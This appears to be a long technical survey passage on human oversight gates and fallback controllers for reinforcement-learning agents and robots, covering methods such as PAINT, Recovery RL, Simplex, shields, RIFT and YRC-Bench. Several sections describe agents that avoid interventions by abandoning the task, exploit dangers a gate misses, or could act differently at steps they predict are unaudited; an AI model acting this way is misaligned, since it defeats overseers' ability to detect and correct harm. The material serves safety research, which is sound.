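Some gates call a human only after something has gone wrong. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) deals with robots that practise on their own and occasionally get into a state they cannot leave, for example by pushing an object off the table. Normally somebody has to watch the robot and put the object back. The paper's method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise these irreversible states and calls for a reset when the classifier estimates a less than 50% chance that the robot can still recover.

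A person can label examples for the classifier without checking every state in a recording. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so she only needs to find the first. She judges whether the state at the midpoint is irreversible, which tells her which half contains the first irreversible state, and then does the same with that half. Finding it in a recording of 25,000 steps takes about 15 checks.

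All the tasks were simulated, and a simulator can supply the labels and resets that a person would have to provide in reality. In two manipulation tasks, the robot needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one every 25,000 steps. In a maze, 3,260 labels were enough to classify all 200,000 states the agent visited.

Calling late is acceptable when the worst outcome is a dropped mug, because the robot can wait for somebody to pick it up, but it is useless when the irreversible state is itself the harm. The classifier indirectly helps prevent such states, since training penalises the robot for entering them, but the robot must first enter some to learn what they look like. Xie and colleagues warn that if a robot first meets an irreversible state late in training, the classifier may misclassify it as normal, leaving the robot stuck without calling for help.

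An agent can also be stuck without having done anything irreversible, for example when it keeps pushing a plug against the edge of a socket. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, detect this from the trend in the estimated value of the agent's situation, V, which rises towards 1 as the task nears completion:

risk = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, ε is the progress expected per step, and the sum covers a window of recent steps. One bad step barely changes the risk, but a long run without progress raises it. When the risk crosses the threshold, a second program tries to steer the robot back to a promising position, and a person helps only if that is not enough.

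The tests used a real operator and a real robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% with a human gate to 14.6%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but each average is based on 100 test episodes, so the difference could be due to chance.

The gate's successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), is a program that learns during training when to step in. It chooses repeatedly between the robot's own policy and two automatic helpers, and receives a small penalty for using a helper. At intervals it withholds help for a while to test what the robot can now do alone. Without these trials, a gate that always helped would provide no evidence that the robot no longer needed it. In a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from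 zero to 88%.

A real operator again supervised a real arm, and controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, against 54% with a human gate. The robot still had help on an average of 56% of steps, nearly all of it from the automatic helpers. The operator could also override the robot at any moment for safety, and the learned gate had no part in that decision. Somebody therefore had to watch for danger throughout, and the 0.77% does not include that time.

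Both these gates detect a lack of progress, which is different from danger. For example, a car driving too fast towards a junction keeps making progress until shortly before it crashes.

### What taking over costs a person

A call helps only if the person can respond in time to prevent the harm. They have to notice the call, work out what is happening and act, and the correction needs time to take effect. In driving simulators, people typically need a few seconds to resume control after an alert, and longer if they were busy with something else. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 150 metres in five seconds. A warning as late as the APE-X agent's in Beamrider would not give a person enough time to respond.

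Saunders and colleagues' overseers needed 0.8 seconds on average to judge a frame of Pong, even though they were already watching and knew what to look for, so the researchers had to slow the game down. That is not possible on a road, and the researchers point out that this kind of oversight cannot work for tasks that are inherently fast.

Human oversight is much easier when a task can pause. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in some settings a gate could block any action that may lead to a new state and send it to a person to judge later. A slow human response then only delays the task. Pausing doesn't help when the system misses a safety-critical state, because then it doesn't call anyone.

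Calling a person also disrupts whatever they were doing. In a study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people looked after three simulated robots and played a card-matching memory game whenever no robot needed them. They found 33.0 pairs of cards on average with ThriftyDAgger, which interrupted them 7.9 times, and 17.7 pairs with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them 22.1 times. Much of the difference arose because ThriftyDAgger left them more time to play. But they also found about a quarter more pairs for each step they had free with ThriftyDAgger, as one would expect if interruptions make people lose track of the cards.

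The robots also did better with ThriftyDAgger, completing 9.2 tasks compared with 3.0 with SafeDAgger. When the same people had no game to play and watched all three robots continuously, the robots completed 5.1 tasks. Hoque and colleagues suspect that monitoring several robots at once is too difficult. Continuous attention is therefore not necessarily better than well-timed calls, at least when one person oversees several robots.

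Continuous watching is also tiring. On a scale up to 5, students in Xue and colleagues' experiment rated the concentration they needed at 4.5 and 4.7 for the two human gates and at 1.6 for the new method. They rated their anxiety at 3.5 and 4.3 for the gates and at 2.0 for the new method. Xue and colleagues think the students felt less stress with the new method partly because they were no longer directly responsible for safety violations. In real operation, however, somebody has to be responsible for those violations.

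Even motivated overseers make mistakes. After the first Road Runner blocker failed, Saunders and colleagues reviewed the 20,000 frames they had used to train it and found errors in their own labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the blocker, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

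## Restricting actions and switching to a fallback controller

When a person cannot respond in time, a program has to act instead. In a flagged state, the program can remove the dangerous actions and let the agent choose among the rest, or replace the agent's action with a safer one. It can also hand control to a fallback controller until the danger has passed. Removing one action is enough if all the others are safe, but a car that must brake for several seconds needs a fallback controller.

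### Switching on the probability of harm

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, base the switch on a learned estimate of the probability of harm:

risk(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ]

Here cₜ is 1 if the agent breaks a safety constraint at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor used only for risk. An episode ends at the first violation, so with γ = 1 the risk is the probability that a violation will ever happen. If the risk of the agent's proposed action is at or below a threshold ε, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to reduce risk, picks the action.

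Like ThriftyDAgger's risk score, this estimate concerns only the agent's next action. Unlike a criticality score, it keeps harm separate from reward. Suppose overtaking earns 20 points but carries a 10% chance of a crash that loses 50, while waiting earns 5 points and is safe. Overtaking is worth 15 points on average, so an agent that maximises reward will overtake. The best-minus-worst score is 10, the same as if overtaking were harmless and earned 15. With ε at 5%, the risk rule blocks overtaking because the chance of a crash is 10%, however many points it earns.

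The discount determines how early the rule can fire. With γ = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a risk of only 0.12. A gate with a threshold of 0.2 would leave the agent in control until 15 steps before the crash, which may not be early enough.

### The last recoverable moment

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs this distance to stop:

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

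A gate that fires 30 metres before an obstacle correctly predicts a crash but fires too late to prevent it. Braking halves the impact speed to 10 m/s, which may save a life, but the car still hits the obstacle. A test that only counts correct predictions would record this alarm as a complete success.

Forty metres is also the minimum under ideal conditions. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car needs 50 metres. If a wet road then halves the braking force, it needs 90. With a person who takes five seconds to react, it needs 140 metres even on a dry road.

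*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the *recoverable* states as those from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Because a gate checks the state only at intervals, engineers commonly shrink this set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how much time passes between checks. If the car is recoverable only at 40 metres or more and travels 2 metres in the 0.1 seconds between checks, it could pass one check at 41 metres and be at 39 metres by the next. The gate therefore has to fire at 42 metres.

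Recoverability in this sense depends on the fallback. A car 30 metres from an obstacle cannot stop in time but might be able to steer around it. A fallback that only brakes has to take over at 40 metres or more, while one that can also steer may be able to take over later. Engineers who change the fallback therefore have to recalculate when the gate should fire.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers were using this idea long before deep reinforcement learning. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the Simplex architecture dates from about 20 years earlier. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that it was originally meant to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems.

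Simplex has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers verify the fallback and the monitor in advance. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the monitor always switches in time, the system stays safe whatever the first controller does. The proof relies on a model of the physical system, so the guarantee can fail if the brakes are worn or the load is different from what the model assumes.

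Unlike the main controller, the fallback does not have to be able to do the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses this difference and proposes using such a fallback with today's learned controllers. Its monitor can decide when to switch by using real-time reachability, which calculates, within the available computing time, where the system could end up in the near future.

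In many Simplex systems, the fallback halts the machine, but stopping is not always safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic ground-collision avoidance system whose fallback rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. An artificial pancreas that stops delivering insulin protects the patient from low blood sugar but may let blood sugar rise too far. A car that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train.

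Stopping can be dangerous even when standing still is safe. For example, hard braking can cause a collision if a lorry is close behind. The fallback has to be safe from the state in which it takes over, and the gate triggers it when the car is already moving fast or close to something. Testing a fallback from ordinary starting positions is therefore weak evidence of whether it will work when needed.

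One way to deal with this is to check the fallback while the system is running. Before each step, a program simulates what would happen if the fallback took over after it. If the simulated path is safe, the program stores it and allows the step. If not, the system follows the last stored path. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

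Another problem is when to return control to the original controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the fallback stays in control forever. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control once the system is safe and stable. This restores performance, but the original controller may repeat its mistake in the same situation.

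### Shields computed from a model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a *shield*, which uses a set of safe states computed in advance to decide which actions to forbid. The method requires a safety rule, such as "the tank never overflows", written in a formal language, and a simplified model of what the environment might do. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model permits. It finds all the states from which the agent can be sure of never breaking the rule, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those states.

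This identifies safety-critical states without a score. They are the states in which the shield forbids some actions and allows others.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry, so neither position is safe indefinitely.

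The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it could add 6 litres before it can close again, which would bring a tank holding 94 litres to the limit of 100. A rule that reacted only when the tank was nearly full would act too late.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second method also works with an agent that was already trained without a shield. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then picks the first safe one.

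Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, prevents every violation and forbids no more than necessary. All three results depend on the model. If a faulty inlet let in 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. An overcautious model would make the shield forbid safe actions. If the model allowed for an inflow of 5 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 84 litres, even though the real tank has plenty of room.

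Someone also has to build the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this for small grid worlds. A single command generates the model, and the shield is ready before training starts. In one grid world, where the agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava, the shield uses the probability of reaching the lava, and the user can set the threshold. This automation is possible because the simulator's code already contains the complete rules of the grid world, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for a city street.

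### A fallback learned from experience

Recovery RL needs no such model, because it trains one network to estimate risk and another to act as the fallback. Thananjeyan and colleagues first collected examples of violations under controlled conditions, for instance by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. They trained both networks on these examples before the agent started its task and continued training them during it. In a task where the agent had to pull out a block without toppling others, 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

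They compared the method with five others that train a single policy to be both safe and successful, using this measure:

efficiency = (successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it scored about three times as high, but this test used only three runs per method.

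The ratio doesn't show how many violations happened. An agent with 100 successes and 4 violations scores 20.2, and one with 1,000 successes and 49 violations scores almost the same. If each violation injures somebody, the difference between 4 and 49 matters more than the ratio. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that their method also caused fewer violations than the other methods while succeeding about as often.

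In the two block-pulling tasks, a fallback controller that planned ahead with a learned model of the environment did much better than one that chose the action with the lowest estimated risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the risk estimate.

In most tasks, the fallback was already in control when violations occurred. The gate had detected the danger, but either it fired too late or the fallback failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same gate could call a human supervisor instead. A supervisor would help if the fallback was incompetent, but not if the gate fired too late for anyone to prevent the violation.

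### Looking ahead before acting

A blocker that judges only the next action, like the human-trained one of Saunders and colleagues, works when the agent can avoid a catastrophe at the last moment. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, designed a method called MBHI for cases in which it cannot. Before each action, the program uses a learned model of the environment to imagine the next several steps under the agent's current policy. A blocker trained on human labels estimates the probability of catastrophe at each imagined step:

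p = highest estimated probability over the next C steps

If p exceeds a threshold, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads away from danger, and the agent carries out the first action. The program then checks p again.

This makes the human's job easier, because the labellers only had to mark the obstacle itself as dangerous and did not have to judge how early the agent needed to brake. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for the harder ones.

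Two of the five simulated tasks show why looking ahead matters. In both, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The pucks differ only in how quickly they can accelerate and brake. One can stop immediately, but the other needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed. Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with a version of the earlier blocker that used the same planner but did not look ahead. This version protected the first puck but failed with the second, while almost no catastrophes occurred with either puck under MBHI.

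In the other three tasks, which involved a robot arm and a four-legged robot, MBHI reduced catastrophes but is not guaranteed to prevent them. The user also has to set the number of imagined steps high enough for the task. Once it was high enough for the pucks, increasing it further required more computation without preventing many more catastrophes.

An earlier experiment suggests that a planner can also help by producing better data for the blocker. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) had a person oversee the first 1,000 steps while a planner controlled the agent, then trained a blocker to take over the oversight. In two grid worlds, their agents caused 7 and 22 catastrophes during training, compared with 54 and 157 for a standard learning method with a blocker. Part of the gain came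 from the planner, since agents using it caused fewer catastrophes than the standard method even without a blocker. The smaller world had only 16 squares, so seven catastrophes is still a lot.

### An early warning is only half a fallback

Tests of SMARLA, the monitor that uses an agent's action values to predict whether an episode will end in a violation, show how much the time available can vary. Zolfagharian and colleagues ran it on 1,000 episodes of each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart without leaving the track, driving a weak car out of a valley without crossing the left border, and driving on a highway without a collision. The monitor raised an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a violation passed 50%.

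| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Car in a valley | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |

The first two results leave plenty of time for a fallback. On the highway, the monitor missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Its correct alarms left only about three steps on average. Its predictions came "halfway through" the episode there too, but half of a short episode may not be long enough to brake.

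Waiting for more certainty would reduce false alarms but leave less time to respond. If the monitor waited until the lower end of the interval passed 50%, false alarms in the cart task would fall from 11 to none, but the shortest warning would shrink from 67 steps to 8.

Zolfagharian and colleagues let every episode continue after the alarm, so they did not test whether a fallback could have prevented the violations. A designer who added one would also have to decide when to return control to the agent. The monitor predicts violations from a record of all the kinds of state the agent has visited during the episode. After the fallback had prevented a violation, the states that triggered the alarm would still be in that record and could keep the estimated risk high. The designer would need to clear the record or add a separate rule for ending the intervention.

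### What a protected agent learns

Overriding an agent during training changes what it learns. Suppose an agent tries to drive towards a cliff and a shield makes it brake. The learning algorithm then needs a rule for which action to credit with the result. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The algorithm can penalise the proposed action, which teaches the agent to avoid it without going over the cliff, or it can treat the proposed action as if it had produced the result of braking.

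With the second option, the agent may learn that heading for the cliff is fine because the shield always brakes. The first option doesn't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions either, so the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases. If developers switch it off, for example to save computing time, an agent that depends on it may be more dangerous than one that never had a shield.

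Recovery RL uses the second option. When the fallback overrides the agent, the training data pair the agent's proposed action with the outcome of the fallback's action. In an experiment without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task, because it could not connect its proposals with their results. Relabelling solves that problem but gives the agent no direct reason to stop proposing risky actions, unless being overridden slows it down.

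Xu and colleagues also trained agents without a penalty. For the puck tasks, they calculated that an agent with no knowledge of the forbidden area would cross it about a quarter of the time. With 100 points for reaching the target and −100 for a catastrophe, it would average 50 points. The agents trained without a penalty scored somewhat higher, because the blocker occasionally failed and let them experience a catastrophe. But their results varied widely, and they never found the best policy.

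They addressed this with a penalty that grows with the blocker's estimate of danger, so the agent learns to keep its distance before intervention is needed. A larger penalty close to the danger further reduced catastrophes during training but made the task harder to learn. Extending the heavily penalised area too far slowed learning without preventing more catastrophes.

Phan and colleagues instead retrain the controller after it triggers a switch to the fallback, and report that this can make the controller safer without much loss of performance. They tried this on systems including a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

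### Avoiding interventions instead of harm

Penalizing interventions can also teach an agent to avoid the situations where they occur instead of acting safely in them. If a supervisor stops a lunar lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground, the lander can avoid interventions either by landing gently or by never going near the ground. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, found that an agent trained only to avoid interventions never went near the ground.

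They explain why geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest interventions form one of its faces. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, that face is a single point, so avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task perfectly. If the supervisor stops only one disastrous action, the face is large and contains many useless policies.

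Their remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy that already has some idea of the task and penalises departures from it. It maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))]

over all steps t. Here φ is the probability of an intervention, D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the starting policy π₀, and ω sets the weight of that difference. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best solution to a problem of this form never has a higher intervention rate than the starting policy. The rate is strictly lower unless the starting policy already had the lowest rate possible. With a bonus for randomness in place of the comparison with π₀, the intervention rate can get worse.

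The proof concerns interventions, not harm or task success. If the starting policy has a dangerous habit that the supervisor never stops, RIFT has no signal for removing it. The result is also limited to the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates.

In simulations, RIFT did better than training only to avoid interventions, especially when the supervisor intervened rarely and the starting policy was good. The simulated lander learned to land, and the method still worked when interventions were delayed. But when Pronovost and colleagues used a starting policy that had learned only from interventions, that policy succeeded nearly half the time and RIFT barely improved it. The starting policy has to supply the knowledge of the task that the interventions lack. All the supervisors were programs, so these results don't show how well the method works with people, whose reasons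 for intervening are less consistent.

The same problem can arise when a gate triggers the intervention instead of a person. If training penalises an agent each time the gate fires, fewer interventions may mean that the agent has become safer, that it has stopped doing the task, or that, like the Road Runner agent, it has found dangers the gate does not detect. To tell these apart, developers also have to count accidents and completed tasks.

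## Dangerous situations that the scores miss

A supervisor or fallback controller can act only when a state's score exceeds the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of the destructions that Grushin and colleagues' scores missed in Beamrider, but it does not help if the agent's value estimates don't reflect the danger at all. This can happen when the danger comes from the agent's own policy, when the reward leaves out the harm, or when the situation is unlike anything in training.

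### Harms outside the reward

Action values predict reward, so harm that doesn't reduce the reward doesn't lower them. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for arriving on time might come up behind somebody on crutches. If brushing past has a value of 10 and waiting has a value of 9.9, the gap is only 0.1 and the state looks routine, even though brushing past could knock the person over. More training would not raise the score, because the values already predict the reward accurately.

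The agent may not even register what matters. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so agents could earn the points just by running right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

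They also examined the agent's critic, the network that estimates the return from each state. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. A criticality score based on such estimates would probably show nothing unusual when the agent jumps over the coin.

Missing a coin harms nobody, and the coin was part of the reward. But the agent learned to ignore something it did not need to notice to earn its reward in training. Many hazards are also things an agent can ignore in training and still earn its reward.

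Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that the gap extends to the agent's internal representation of the game. They trained two gates on levels with the coin in random places, which could not be done in advance for a real gate. The gate that received the screen image called an expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other gate, which received only the features that the agent's network computes from the image, called 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. It had learned to call for help near ledges, where the coin often was, whether or not a coin was there.

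The best remedy is a separate estimate of harm, such as Thananjeyan and colleagues' risk estimate or the classifier that Xie and colleagues train to recognise irreversible states. Such an estimate learns from examples of harm, so it is unaffected by what the reward leaves out. Where collecting examples would be impractical, experts can label dangerous situations instead. Trinh and colleagues' result suggests that a harm estimate should use the sensor data directly, since one that relies on the agent's internal features may miss the same dangers as the agent.

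Neither remedy covers a harm that nobody thought to record or label. If the robot's developers label collisions but not blocked wheelchair ramps, the estimated harm will stay low while the robot parks on a ramp. More varied training can help the agent notice more. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to head for the coin.

### Unreliable values in unfamiliar states

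A neural network produces action values even for states unlike any in its training, and those values can look normal. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) tested an agent in a simulated roundabout with new combinations of familiar kinds of traffic. They plotted its action values beside the returns it went on to earn, in both successful and failed attempts. The values were similar to those for familiar traffic, which they took as a sign that the network had partly memorised its outputs. More data from the same training environment would not have solved the problem, because the new combinations never occur there.

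Even a small change can make a situation unfamiliar. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a trained agent on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player travels along the segments of a grid and earns points for each one it fills in. They started the agent in its usual position, but with one segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

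They propose measuring how wrong an agent's expectations are in such states:

value estimate error = estimated return − return the policy actually earns

If an agent expects 1,000 points and earns 100, the error of 900 does not necessarily make its criticality score wrong. The gap between the best and worst actions is unchanged if the network overestimates every action by 900 points. The score fails when the errors differ between actions, for instance when two actions are worth 10 and −40 but the network rates them at 10 and 9. Duan and colleagues' comparison covers the level of the values rather than the gaps between actions, so it shows that the scores rest on unreliable numbers, but not how often the scores miss a danger.

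In unfamiliar conditions, an agent's value estimates may also stop matching its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues altered CoinRun so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's value estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the policy continued through it all 114 times the agent reached it. A score computed from the critic would have measured the stakes for a policy other than the one the agent was following.

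Scores based on entropy can miss dangerous states that are unfamiliar to the agent. Huang and colleagues treat low policy entropy as the sign of a critical state, but *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) proposes using high policy entropy as a sign that a state is unfamiliar. If an agent becomes undecided in a state that is both unfamiliar and dangerous, Huang and colleagues' rule will classify the state as routine.

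One remedy is to estimate how reliable the values are, for example by measuring how much several copies of the value network disagree, as ThriftyDAgger does with copies of its policy. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) found that uncertainty estimates of this kind can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar states. Methods based on several copies tended to be more reliable than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network. When the copies disagree, the gate can call a person even if the criticality score is low. This fails if all the copies make the same mistake, as they might if they had all learned to ignore the coin.

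### Small losses that add up

A criticality gate checks one step at a time, so it can miss a large loss that builds up from small ones. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 unflagged steps that each lose 0.02, and one flagged step that would lose 50. The unflagged steps lose 100 in total, twice as much as the flagged one would. Lowering the threshold to flag them wouldn't help, because preventing a loss of 0.02 is rarely worth a person's time.

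Small risks build up in the same way. If each step carries a 0.02% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 5,000 steps is about 63%.

Random audits can reveal such losses. If a reviewer examines 100 of the 5,000 unflagged steps and finds an average loss of 0.02 per step, the estimated total loss across all 5,000 is 100. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between steps, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 50, which is rough but enough to show that something is wrong. Audits are much worse at finding rare disasters. If one unflagged step in 500 is seriously dangerous, a sample of 100 has only about an 18% chance of including any.

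Random selection also makes the reviewed steps harder for an agent to predict than if people reviewed only the highest scores. An agent that could predict them might behave differently at other steps. A ranking of critical steps would help someone who wanted to disturb the agent, so developers should restrict access to the ranking.

A running total can catch small losses that accumulate during operation. The gate adds up the estimated losses since the last review and calls a person when the sum reaches a limit. With a limit of 10 and a loss of 0.02 per step, it would call someone every 500 steps. The reviewer can then look at all the steps since the last review and have the policy changed, which does more good than correcting one step. If the score rates each small loss at zero, the total also stays at zero. The gate can instead use the average loss found in the audits, which is more realistic.

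### A guarantee for asking when the situation is new

The main alternative to criticality is a simple rule that the agent asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar. This rule does not require the agent to predict what the harm would be. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that an agent using a version of this rule can avoid catastrophe almost as well as a human mentor while asking for help less and less often.

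In their model, an agent faces T situations in turn. In each, it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The chance of getting through all T steps safely is the product of these probabilities, and the agent's regret is

regret = Π μ(mentor's actions) − Π μ(agent's actions)

The goal is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. In ordinary learning theory, only the average regret per step has to approach zero, but that would not be enough here because many small risks can add up to near-certain catastrophe.

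The proof needs three assumptions:

- **A mentor is always available.** The guarantee is relative to this mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor is careless.
- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the agent does in situation x what the mentor would do in situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.
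- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic.

Without the last assumption, the task is impossible in the worst case. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in the others. If there are far more sections than questions the agent can ask, it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but over enough steps the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

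With all three assumptions, the following procedure works:

1. Keep a list of candidate policies with weights, and choose one at random according to its weight.
2. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor, however familiar the situation is. Reduce the weights of the candidates that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, look for an earlier situation in which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy now proposes. If none is close enough, ask. If one is, take the action.

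The random questions keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits how much each mistake can raise the risk of catastrophe. If L is 0.1 and the nearest such situation is 0.02 away, the increase is at most 0.002.

For the choice of distance that Plaut and colleagues recommend, the bounds grow with T as follows, leaving out constants and other factors:

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

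questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T

Here n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring the logarithm too, the limit for a million steps is about 100,000 questions if n is 1, 250,000 if n is 2 and 720,000 if n is 10. With a raw camera image, which has thousands of pixels, the agent could ask at almost every step and stay within the limit. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions, so they are not a practical estimate of a supervisor's workload.

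A shorter description of each situation would reduce n, but it would also change which situations count as similar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, describing the spots by size alone would make two very different cases look alike. In a highly critical state, a tiny difference can likewise separate safety from disaster. When it does, L has to be very large, which weakens the guarantee.

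The 2025 paper extends the result to environments where an action can permanently change what the agent is able to do later. The agent must also earn reward, since it could otherwise stay safe by doing nothing useful. Both its average reward shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help approach zero. The agent needs a way to measure how much a situation differs from earlier ones, which the paper acknowledges is far from trivial.

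### Novelty detectors in practice

In their CoinRun experiments, Trinh and colleagues first tried five gates that call for help when the agent's action probabilities suggest that it is unsure. All five did better than no help, but they mostly called at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin in an unexpected place.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns a compact region around the training data and measures how far each new input is from the region's centre. It did better than the five gates, especially when it used the agent's internal features, but its requests for help did not correlate with the appearance of the misplaced coin. Asking at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the gates based on action probabilities. They suspect that random requests bring in the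 expert early, before the agent makes its mistake.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, supports the same conclusion. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, tests how well methods decide when a novice agent should yield control to an expert and when it should take control back. The study evaluated 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The novice had mastered its training tasks but was tested on different ones, such as larger mazes or blocks of other colours. The gate was trained without access to the expert, which was a program.

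The designer of such a gate has to set its threshold without access to the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore choose it by simulating the handover on the training tasks. They train a deliberately weak agent to stand in for the novice, use the real novice in place of the expert, and keep the threshold that works best. They score each gate by its reward minus a penalty for every step under expert control, averaged over a range of penalties.

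No method came first in more than three environments, though this somewhat exaggerates how much the results varied, because several methods were close variants that could take wins from one another. Random asking, with its frequency tuned in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Gates based on the novice's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. Gates trained directly on the test tasks, with the expert present, did substantially better in 10 environments, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Choosing the thresholds under real test conditions made little difference in most environments, so the rehearsal was not the main weakness.

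Among the gates with access to the test, those that received the raw observations outperformed those that received only information from inside the novice in 15 of the 19 environments. This supports the case for giving a gate direct access to the observations.

The benchmark does not show whether novelty or criticality is the better signal, because apart from the gates trained on the test, none of the methods estimates how much the choice of action matters. The confidence gates call for help when the novice is unsure, whereas Lin and colleagues' spread marks a state as critical when the agent strongly prefers one action. The scores measure reward, not harm, so a gate could score well on average and still fail to call for help the one time it would have prevented an injury. Danesh and colleagues note that simulated experts may not reproduce the variability and biases of people, and that real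 requests for help are not all equally burdensome.

### Choosing between novelty and criticality

Criticality is a better trigger than a novelty detector when the agent works in conditions like those it trained in, simulations have confirmed the criticality scores, and the values reflect the harms that matter. It can flag the delicate parts of a familiar task, which a novelty detector would miss.

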